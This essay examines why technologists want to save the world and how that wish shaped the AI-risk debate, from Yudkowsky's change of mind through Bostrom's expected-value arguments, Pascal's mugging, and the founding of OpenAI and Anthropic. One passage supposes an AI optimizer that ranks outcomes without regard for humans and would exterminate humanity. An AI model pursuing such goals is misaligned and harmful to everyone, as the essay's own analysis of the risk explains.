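# The wish to save the world among technologists and its part in the debate about AI risk

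## What the wish to save the world is and where it came from

The wish to save the world is the desire to devote one's work to preventing or solving a problem that affects all of humanity. People in the technology industry often express it in company mission statements, letters about their charitable giving, and accounts of why they chose their careers. Since about 2000, a small but growing number have focused it on artificial intelligence (AI). They believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or leave people without control of their future, and that preventing this is the most important work anyone can do. Others who say they share this wish want to build advanced AI first, because they expect it to end disease and poverty or think it would be safer in their own hands than in a rival's.

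Both sides of the debate use three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, so a terrible war from which humanity could recover would not count.

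### Duty, profit, fame and the wish

The wish to save the world concerns which problem to work on, and people who have it want to help everyone, including people not yet born. Ordinary professional ethics concerns how people do the jobs they already have. For example, a civil engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge is meeting a duty to those who will cross it.

The wish to save the world also differs from the desire for money or renown. Nachtwey and Seidl (2020), in *The Solutionist Ethic and the Spirit of Digital Capitalism*, sort the moral reasons that people in business give for what they do. A merchant measures worth by price, an engineer by technical performance, and a celebrity by fame. They add "solutionism" to these older categories, a term from the writer Evgeny Morozov, in which worth comes from solving society's key problems. Solutionism is narrower than the wish to save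 the world, because a solutionist assumes that an entrepreneur will supply the remedy and that it will be a technology, while some people hope to save the world by stopping a technology.

One person can want all of these things at once, and people in Silicon Valley usually believe that they go together and that a good company makes money by doing good. Nachtwey and Seidl concede that when profit and doing good conflicted, most technology companies chose profit. But they think the belief still helps to justify a business to its staff and the public, and can sway a decision when nobody knows which course would earn the most.

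Nobody can observe a motive directly, so the case for sincerity rests on what people say and do. Nachtwey and Seidl argue from interviews, insiders' stories and anecdotes that most technology leaders are sincere. In one anecdote, Astro Teller of Google's research arm GoogleX angrily told the producers of the television comedy *Silicon Valley* that his people did things that would change the world, then walked out of the meeting. Nachtwey and Seidl take his reaction as a sign of sincerity, though it could also have come from wounded pride.

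### From the counterculture to the company mission

The belief that tools change society is older than the software industry. *A class for itself?* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) cites histories by John Markoff and Fred Turner that trace the technology elite's outlook to the American counterculture of the 1960s and to the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a directory of tools and books that Stewart Brand launched in 1968. Brand and many of his readers hoped that individuals with the right tools could remake their own lives and then society, without first winning political power. Some of them brought this hope to personal computing and later to the internet.

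Companies turned the wish to save the world into a promise. To see how far that promise had spread, Nachtwey and Seidl trained a classification program on hand-coded documents and ran it on three large collections of text. They found that solutionist ideas were central among technology elites and gaining ground in the wider technology milieu, but had not yet taken hold in how people justify capitalism more generally.

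Brockmann and colleagues studied the 100 richest people in technology on a 2017 *Forbes* list, 94 of them men, with a combined fortune of about $1.08 trillion. The researchers asked all 100 for interviews but got only one, so they used published text instead. They collected 49,790 tweets from the 30 people on the list who had verified English-language Twitter accounts and compared them with an equal number from a random sample of American users. They also used the mission statements of 60 charitable foundations and 17 letters that people on the list had written on joining the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth.

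A program counted how often words from prepared lists occurred, ignoring grammar and context, and scored each text for positive and negative emotion. Tweets make up most of the data, but they are mostly evidence about something other than the sense of mission. The technology elite used words related to merit in about twice as many tweets as ordinary users did (4,633 against 2,267).

Brockmann and colleagues relied on the letters and the foundation pages to study the mission itself. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, wrote of making the world better for future generations, and the Indian software magnate Azim Premji wrote of a better world for the less privileged. The technology donors' letters had about half as many religious words, relative to their length, as those of other signatories, and more positive words. Among the foundations, those with the youngest founders had the warmest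 tone, and their most frequent word was "can". Neither "state" nor "government" was among the 50 most common words, although the foundations focused mainly on education and research, which governments largely pay for. One would expect this if the founders inherited their views from a movement that preferred tools to politics, but a word count cannot establish that they did.

The paper contradicts itself on whether the mission sets technologists apart. Its abstract says the technology elite promise to "make the world a better place" no differently from other extremely wealthy people, but its discussion credits technology donors with a more expansive and positive vision than other signatories of the pledge. The abstract's claim is safer, because the figures reported for the letters concern tone and vocabulary. Very rich people commonly profess this aim, at least when announcing a gift, and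 those from technology do so in more secular and more cheerful language.

The paper also acknowledges that public relations staff may write the tweets. It replies that other rich donors can afford such staff too and still sound different, and that the staff presumably express their employers' views. These replies support the claim that the groups differ, but they don't show that either group is sincere. The sample is a more important limitation for the debate about AI, because it consists of billionaires, most of them middle-aged, and leaves out the programmers and researchers who have changed careers over the danger. A better world is also a much vaguer aim than preventing extinction.

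### Two movements that named a problem

People who want to improve the world still have to choose which problem to work on. Effective altruism, which grew up around a group of Oxford philosophers in about 2010, is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its early members mostly compared charities, for instance by estimating how many lives a given sum would save if spent on mosquito nets. Some of them later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people could live in it. This view led readily to concern about existential risk, since extinction would prevent all those people from existing.

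The rationalist community overlaps with effective altruism and has older roots. It is the network around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and essayist, and the forum LessWrong, which he founded in 2009. Its members study the errors that psychologists have found in human reasoning and try to avoid them. Much of the early discussion of AI risk took place among them. Yudkowsky's history shows how the wish to save the world came to focus on AI, which he first saw as the way to save it and later as the danger.

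### Yudkowsky's change of mind

He got the idea from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities more intelligent than humans, a change he compared to the rise of human life on Earth. He called this change a singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it. Vinge presented the essay at a symposium that NASA helped sponsor, and the *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine descended from Brand's catalog, printed a version the same year.

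Yudkowsky came across the thought in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he immediately agreed with it and knew how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, at 17, he advertised two of his web pages in a mailing-list message, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), and offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

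He soon had an argument for the hurry, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed with some embarrassment. It used expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose that life has meaning with probability *p*, and that an action *a* is then worth *V(a)*. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero. The expected value of the action is

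*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *V(a)*.

The probability *p* that life has meaning multiplies the value of every option equally, so it cannot change which option is best, and one may act as though life certainly has meaning. Humans had argued for millennia about what that meaning was. The young Yudkowsky concluded that they needed a superintelligence to find out, and that building one was therefore right if anything was. He answered the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity by saying that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right and the objection had no force.

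The algebra is sound, but Yudkowsky wrongly assumed that a superintelligence that could work out what is right would also do it. He thought any mind that discovered a moral truth would feel bound by it, which ruled out a machine that was very capable but indifferent to human beings. He already believed in one existential risk, from weapons built by molecular nanotechnology (machinery that assembles matter atom by atom), but he took that danger as a reason to build superintelligence sooner, before the weapons arrived.

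In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out the technologies, resources and actions that he thought would bring about superintelligence, and proposed an institution for the purpose. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000. Yudkowsky soon began to have doubts. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his long design paper for the institute, treated whether a mind at or above the human level would benefit the world as a separate question, and described features meant to make such a mind benevolent. By his later account, he regarded these features as a precaution at the time, and was unsure whether a superintelligence could pursue a goal that was worthless to humans.

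Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he changed his mind because of a plot device in a story he was writing, a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to occur with no mind behind it. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw all three as optimization processes, his name for anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of what is possible. An artificial optimizer would need a model that linked possible actions to their outcomes, and a function that ranked the outcomes. Nothing in this design favours one ranking over another. If the ranking left out human survival, the machine would steer towards a future without humans as efficiently as towards any other. Yudkowsky then looked again at the goal system he had proposed in 1997. He decided that, so far as it was coherent at all, it would have exterminated humanity and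 turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates this reckoning to late 2002. He refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him when he needed humbling. He also refused to excuse himself on the grounds that he had never had any code to run, since he had fully intended to build the AI. Until then, he wrote, he had accepted in principle that humanity could fail, without feeling it as a real possibility. Good intentions and being the most careful project in the field would not have helped if the design was wrong. He resolved to go no further until he knew it was safe.

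Yudkowsky kept the wish and, for the time being, the aim of building AGI, but he gave up the haste. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments under that essay. Legg thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things, and that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He concluded that a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably not be the first to build AGI, and that its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Yudkowsky replied that researchers could not see what the problem required of them while they were also thinking about their rivals and how much time they had.

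The contents page of *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky, 2017) presents his memoir as an illustration of how irrational belief works, which gives him some reason to sharpen the contrast between the foolish youth and the wiser man. He admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is unsure of the order of events, or even of the years. Still, the 1996 message and the 1999 plan confirm that he wanted superintelligence quickly, and the design paper confirms that he began to worry. His own account is the only evidence of what he was thinking in 2002.

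His ideas spread well beyond LessWrong. According to Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his work on an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI uses each improvement to itself to make further ones, influenced the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). By 2015 effective altruists were debating the subject at a conference at Google.

Several groups now argue over the wish and what it leads to. AI safety researchers, at nonprofit institutes and in companies, try to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, including loss of human control. Frontier labs train the most capable models. The best known are Google DeepMind, which grew out of Legg's company, and OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders cited AI safety as a reason for starting them. Some engineers doubt either the danger or the people who offer to avert it. Some sociologists, historians and other scholars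 of society ask whose interests talk of saving the world serves and which harms it overlooks. Politicians have to decide how far to believe the warnings, which often come from the companies they would regulate.

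## The argument that the size of the stakes creates a duty

People who have turned to existential risk often defend the choice with an argument about numbers. They argue that human feelings do not grow with the number of lives at stake, so people should calculate instead. By that calculation, extinction is far worse than any other disaster because it would also prevent all future lives. Few people work to avert it, so those who can help should. The same reasoning could lead someone to work on asteroids or engineered viruses. It supports working on AI only if AI is the greatest of these dangers, or the one where one more person would help most.

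### Feelings and large numbers

Scope insensitivity is the failure to care more as the number of victims rises. Nate Soares, who later led the institute that Yudkowsky founded, described his own experience of it in *On caring*. He wrote that a star the size of a million Earths and a star the size of a billion Earths both strike him as big. He guessed that his capacity for caring, his "care-o-meter", could handle about 150 people. Saving one life would feel about as good as saving the world, since nobody can have one feeling billions of times stronger than another.

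Soares illustrated the remedy with an imaginary student, Daniel, who meets a fundraiser for wildlife after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Daniel decides that he would give three minutes or $3 to clean one oiled bird. He then multiplies by the number of birds instead of relying on his feelings about thousands of them. At $3 each, about 17,000 birds come to $50,000, and Soares says Daniel must care about them all at least that much. But by the same method hunger, war and the future of humanity matter to Daniel far more, and he ends up unwilling to spend even the three minutes, because the time has better uses. Soares concluded that famous altruists do not feel more than other people do, but have learned to trust the numbers over their feelings.

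The multiplication works only if the last bird is worth as much as the first. Soares treated his flat response to large numbers as a fault in his perception, but another person might regard the same response as part of his own values. *On 'On Caring'*, a reply by a reader who found the essay moving, rejects many of Soares's intuitions but does not try to rebut them, on the grounds that values this deep are hard to change. The premise that each one counts equally is much easier to defend for people than for birds. Few would say that the ten-thousandth victim of an earthquake matters less than the first, and anyone who thinks they matter equally has a reason to distrust a feeling that stays the same as the number of victims rises.

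### What extinction would cost

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) applies multiplication to human extinction. It borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the Earth will remain habitable for perhaps a billion years and only the second war would leave nobody alive to inhabit it. He expected most people to think the opposite. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, similarly makes survival the first priority because people who survive can still solve their other problems.

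To put a number on the loss, Bostrom assumed that lives usually have positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumed that it makes no difference when a life takes place, or whether the person exists yet. If the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, and a life lasts about a century, the future could hold

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

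Suppose that someone reduces the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the reduction is 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. Its expected value is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

By this reckoning, a change in the odds too small for anyone to detect is worth as much as saving 100 million people. Bostrom called 10¹⁶ lives his most conservative estimate, since it leaves out the settlement of space and minds that run on computers. When he included such minds, his lower bound rose to 10⁵² lives. He then assumed that this figure had only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and that the risk was cut by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰). He valued the cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives (10²⁰), but his own inputs give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times as many. The error does not change his conclusion,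 and that is a reason for caution about numbers of this size, which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski has attacked more broadly.

His advice was a rule he named "maxipok": maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

Many people do not accept that someone who may never exist counts as much as someone alive today. They can still use a smaller version of the argument. About 8 billion people are alive, and extinction would kill them all, so cutting the risk by one in a million would save

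8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 8,000 lives

in expectation. Whether this is the best use of anyone's effort depends on the price. If the reduction cost $8 million, each expected life would cost $1,000, which compares well with most ways of saving people. If it cost $80 billion, each would cost $10 million, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Someone who counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives need not worry about the price, because even $80 billion would then save 10 billion expected lives at $8 each. Without the future people, the case depends on evidence about what the work achieves.

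Bostrom also gave reasons that don't depend on adding up lives. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who regarded the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. People may also have a duty to pass on what they inherited from their ancestors. These are good reasons to care about extinction, and a person can accept them without any view on computer minds. But they don't measure how much extinction matters compared with the needs of the sick or the poor, so they cannot show that preventing it comes first.

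### From a neglected problem to a personal duty

Bostrom argued that the world neglects work to prevent human extinction. In August 2012, by his count, the database Scopus listed fewer academic papers on human extinction than on dung beetles or *Star Trek*. He thought this was partly because safety from extinction is a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. Most of those who would enjoy it have not been born and cannot pay, and even a world government would capture only a small part of the benefit. Neglect strengthens the case for working on a problem, because the first people to take it up can choose the most promising tasks. But a count from 2012 is poor evidence of how neglected AI safety is today, when the frontier labs have their own safety researchers.

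Neither Bostrom nor Soares claimed that anyone must take up the work. Soares told his readers that they could be good people without sharing his view, and said he did not want to recruit them through guilt. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. A calculation of expected value can show which action would do the most good, but it takes another premise to show that the action is required, because a person may fail to do the most good without doing wrong.

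Yudkowsky presented a demanding form of duty, heroic responsibility, in his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. LessWrong's page *Heroic responsibility* defines it as the responsibility to get a job done no matter what, without shifting any of it onto others. In the scene that introduces the term, Hermione thinks the responsible way to deal with the bullying of other girls is to tell a teacher. Harry replies that her job ends only when the girls are safe for good, and that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault." He does not accept school rules, someone else's authority or her best efforts as an excuse.

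An engineer with an ordinary sense of duty who finds a dangerous flaw reports it to her manager. An engineer who takes heroic responsibility also checks whether the manager acted, and tries something else if he didn't. Harry, the schoolboy in Yudkowsky's novel, can't be followed literally, since nobody can be at fault for everything that goes wrong in the world. Many readers therefore take him to mean that people choose a problem and then answer for the whole of it. On that reading, heroic responsibility governs how hard and how long someone works on a problem but doesn't help them choose one. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* makes the related point that people can take such responsibility for good or bad causes. Martin Luther King took it upon himself to lead a national movement when he could have stayed a minister in one church, and Osama bin Laden took it upon himself to lead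 a global jihad.

Anyone who already wants to help humanity impartially, and could do so, has a strong reason to act because the stakes are so large. That reason becomes a duty only for someone who also believes people must do the most good they can, or who has already taken on the problem.

### Pascal's mugging

Anyone who always follows expected value can be exploited by a stranger who names a large enough number. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a man who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and even 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. The man is almost certainly lying. But on a standard formal account of simplicity, a claim becomes less probable as the shortest program that describes it grows longer, and a very short program can describe 3^^^^3. The number of victims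 can therefore grow much faster than the probability falls, so the expected loss from refusing to pay is immense.

The name refers to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God. The mugger's version uses only finite numbers. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that would follow the formula and pay the mugger. He wrote that he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and that he had no satisfactory solution to the problem.

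Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal has ten livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The expected value of the promise is then 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

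In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a great enough gain is better than a certain good. Bostrom's example with 10⁵² lives has this form. A person who acted on it would let a billion people die to cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that the problem can arise without magic. Its mugger, who sits in a pub and wants a pint, relies on plausible claims about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

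One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled reason to do this, but concedes that the choice of threshold remains somewhat arbitrary. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that the threshold should be lower than one in a million, since people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of that size. The smaller version of the argument, in which a one-in-a-million reduction in risk saves 8,000 living people, would be above such a threshold. Bostrom's reduction of one in 100 million is a hundred times smaller, and a reasonable person could accept or ignore it. His reduction of 10⁻²⁰ is ten thousand times smaller than the probability for which Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal's mugging defeats this last version of the argument, in which the size of the future is supposed to make up for any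 probability, however low.

### What changes if the risk is 10 per cent

Few people who work on AI safety say they are betting on a tiny probability. Yudkowsky considers the mugger's argument a fallacy and has told others who work on existential risk not to argue from low probabilities of large effects. In one online exchange he put the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity at well over 10 per cent. He said that if someone could show it was under 1 per cent, he would drop AI and turn to other neglected dangers, such as nanotechnology. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. Nobody gave a chance of one in a sextillion and appealed to the size of the future.

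People who fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety, so these answers are evidence of what its workers believe, not of how great the danger is. Surveys of wider groups give widely varying estimates. Bostrom admitted that estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement, including the 10 to 20 per cent that he called fairly typical for all existential risks this century. He also explained that a very low estimate is hard to defend because the analysis behind it may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 per cent. The possibility of error alone contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original estimate.

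If the risk to people now alive is 10 per cent, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, which is alarming even without counting future generations. The only dispute is then over the estimate. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that his opponents give it too little support. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, he criticised the "nontrivial probability gambit". When he argues that a strong claim about the future is implausible and lacks evidence, its defenders reply that it must still have some appreciable probability. His complaint is fair against anyone who assumes a 1 per cent risk without evidence and then multiplies it by 8 billion.

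A high risk of catastrophe does not give any one person a high chance of preventing it, and the usual reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging tends to confuse the two. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* summarises that reply as the claim that reducing the risk is "more like a 1% chance" than an astronomically small one. That figure could describe the danger itself or the whole field's chance of reducing it, but hardly one programmer's chance. Suppose that 10,000 people could together lower the risk from 10 per cent to 9. The average member would then lower it by one in a million and save 8,000 living people in expectation. That probability is small but ordinary, like the chance that one vote decides an election, and the group as a whole has a 1 per cent chance of preventing extinction. The newest recruit may add much less than the average.

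The reply creates a problem for people who also rely on Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. He assumed that humanity could go on for a billion years once it was past the present danger. If every later century also carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. With a billion lives in each, the expected future would hold 10¹⁰ lives, and Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ would be worth 100 lives instead of 100 million. To keep the larger figure, one must believe that the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and counts it among the doubtful claims on which longtermism rests. The version of the argument about people now alive does not depend on it. Thorstad's series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* opens with Bostrom's sentence about 10¹⁶ lives and argues that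 estimates of the value of reducing existential risk have been inflated.

### Whether anyone can know their own effect

The figure of one in a million for each worker is an assumption. Nobody has measured how far a year of AI safety research lowers the risk of extinction, and nobody can rerun the century to find out. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Suppose that a project has six chances in a million of preventing the catastrophe and five in a million of causing it. It then saves 8,000 living people in expectation. If the chance of causing it is instead seven in a million, the project kills 8,000 people in expectation. Larger stakes increase the harm from such an error as well as the possible benefit. Yudkowsky's early career is an example, since for several years he cited an existential risk as a reason to hurry towards the technology he now fears most.

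Bostrom conceded much of this. He warned that attempts at prevention could easily backfire, and that people might use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and so increase the total risk. He also thought that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its side effects on existential risk, good or bad, than for the lives themselves. If so, people who run ordinary charities do not know the full effect of their work either. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post on the mugging took a sensible approach to such cases. He typed a particular string of letters without worrying that it might conceivably cause a vast number of deaths, because it might as easily prevent them.

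To escape that rule, people in AI safety need evidence that their work is more likely to help than to harm. They have some evidence for modest projects, such as a test that finds a dangerous flaw before a company releases a product, but much less for grand ones, such as founding a company to build the technology first. Bostrom thought that the most cost-effective step might be to fund analysis of many risks and possible remedies, which is at least a way to learn which actions help and which do harm. *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* suggests that people who think long-term effects are wholly unknowable could give weight to more than one moral view. They would still have reasons to act, but not a reason to put the survival of humanity above everything else.

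This objection defeats the claim that a particular person's career in AI safety is worth thousands or millions of lives. It is weaker against arguments about what society should do. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) argues that even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent investigation and precautions. A government could accept that conclusion without knowing what any one researcher will achieve. The paper leaves the form of the precautions open and is addressed to people who think the subject is not worth discussing.

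### Duties to people nearby

Most people believe that they owe more to their children, friends and patients than to strangers, and that they should keep promises even when breaking one would do more good. Parents do not normally weigh making a child's supper against the number of strangers they could expect to save in the same half hour. Someone who took Harry's speech literally would have to, because he allows no excuses.

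A parent's special duty to her children gives her little reason to work on AI risk, even though AI threatens them too. If a mother's career lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, it lowers each of her children's risk of dying that way by the same amount, and nobody would think that justifies years of her absence. The case for her career rests almost entirely on the benefit to the other 8 billion people.

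Bostrom's rule, maxipok, allows for special duties. He called it a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, because there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He recommended it for setting priorities within altruism, which he thought too scarce to waste on projects that merely feel good. Special duties refute the claim that the stakes override every other obligation a person has. But Bostrom's advice still applies to someone who has met those duties and is deciding what to do with the rest of her working life or her money.

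Concern for strangers may begin with attachment to particular people. Schwitzgebel's *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes vs. Extending Your Concern* discusses the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who urged people to extend the concern they already have for those close by to those far away. Schwitzgebel leaves open how far people's care really grows this way. If care does grow this way, Soares's advice to stop trusting one's feelings carries a risk, because Daniel's sum began with his pity for a single bird.

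## The argument for saving the world by building AI first

The belief that AI could decide humanity's future can lead people to try to stop it or to build it. Many people who wish to save the world have chosen to build it, including some who think it could kill everyone. Some of them say that advanced AI will cure disease and end poverty, so people will die if it is delayed. Others say that somebody will build it anyway, so careful people should be among the leading developers. This second argument makes sense only if AI is dangerous, while the first can also appeal to people who think AI is harmless.

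### Cures and the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the fullest optimistic case in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that human intelligence had produced science, medicine and a 10,000-fold rise in living standards over 4,000 years, and that AI would add to that intelligence. He predicted that every child would have a patient tutor and every scientist an assistant, that wars would kill fewer people because commanders would make better decisions, and that AI would in time help to cure all diseases. He concluded that developing and spreading AI was "a moral obligation", and that companies should build it as fast and aggressively as they could.

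Andreessen does not fear the AI he wants to build, and he called the idea that it might decide to kill humanity a category error, since a program is not alive and has no more wishes than a toaster. This does not answer Yudkowsky, whose argument requires only a machine that ranks outcomes and acts to bring about the ones it ranks highest. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs objected that it lists the successes of human intelligence and leaves out the weapons. If AI multiplies what intelligence can do, it also multiplies the capacity to make weapons.

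Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that slowing AI at all would cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them was "a form of murder" (reported in Fortune, 2023). Another Fortune article (2023) asked about the lives AI might end, and whether anyone was really calling to slow AI in science and medicine.

A rough calculation can put the deaths from delay and the deaths from a catastrophe on the same scale. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 30 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. The delay then saves more people than it costs if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than

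30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points.

If AI could prevent every death, including those from old age, the figure would double to 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of extra safety work would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9 should therefore accept the delay, even without counting future generations. Anyone who puts the risk at zero, or expects the year to pass without making AI safer, should reject it. If AI will bring the cures, people will die during the delay who could have been saved, but whether to accept that depends on the same disputed estimate of the danger.

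Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, gave the most detailed forecast of the cures in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working together like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guessed that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, cutting cancer by 95 per cent or more, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan to 150.

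Amodei reasoned from the history of biology. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes in general. Amodei concluded that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He did not predict a hundredfold increase because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments must wait for the results of others. The argument is plausible, but all his examples are successes, and they reveal little about how many such discoveries remain.

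Amodei was less confident about reducing poverty, because intelligence does not fix corruption and weak institutions in the way it might cure a disease. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 a head would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's income, and population growth would widen the gap. He also saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy.

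Recent programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, help biologists but can't run a company or break into a computer. If programs like these were enough to produce the forecast cures, governments could avoid the danger by restricting the most general models, and would lose little. Amodei thinks they would not be enough, because the large gains come from an AI that designs and directs experiments as a biologist does. Such an AI would also have many of the abilities that people fear.

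He wrote that the development of AI and many of its benefits seemed inevitable because market forces were driving them, but that people could still change the risks a great deal. He did not offer the cures as Anthropic's reason for existing. If he is right about the market, one more company brings the cures forward only slightly, and its founders need another reason for starting it.

### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

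OpenAI's founders wrote down such a reason before the company existed. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In the longer text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he adds that a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, while the staff would be paid like start-up employees.

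Google had bought DeepMind, Legg's company, the year before. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, and attributed to the company a philosophy of one mind ruling the world. According to exhibits collected by The Tech Emails Files, Altman's early plan was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". The founders worried both about who would control a powerful AI and about whether anyone could control it.

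The public announcement was gentler and named no rival. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company and wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, or how much it could damage society if built or used wrongly. It said that when such AI came within reach, the world would need a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The founders also promised to distribute AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", wording quoted in both Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). By June 2026 the word "safely" was missing from the version on the company's website.

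OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to build AI itself to deal with AGI's effects on society. It had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The charter also named the chief danger of this plan, a late race with no time for precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

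Much of the private correspondence became public because Musk sued. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, and accused Altman and his deputy Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. After a three-week trial in Oakland in 2026, an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had missed the deadline for suing, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge accepted the finding on 18 May and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said he would appeal, the Miami Herald reported.

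The emails are better evidence of the founders' reasoning than the announcement is, because the founders did not write them for publication. But they do not show motive directly. Altman was writing to a rich man whose fear of AI was well known, so he had reason to describe the project in terms that would appeal to him.

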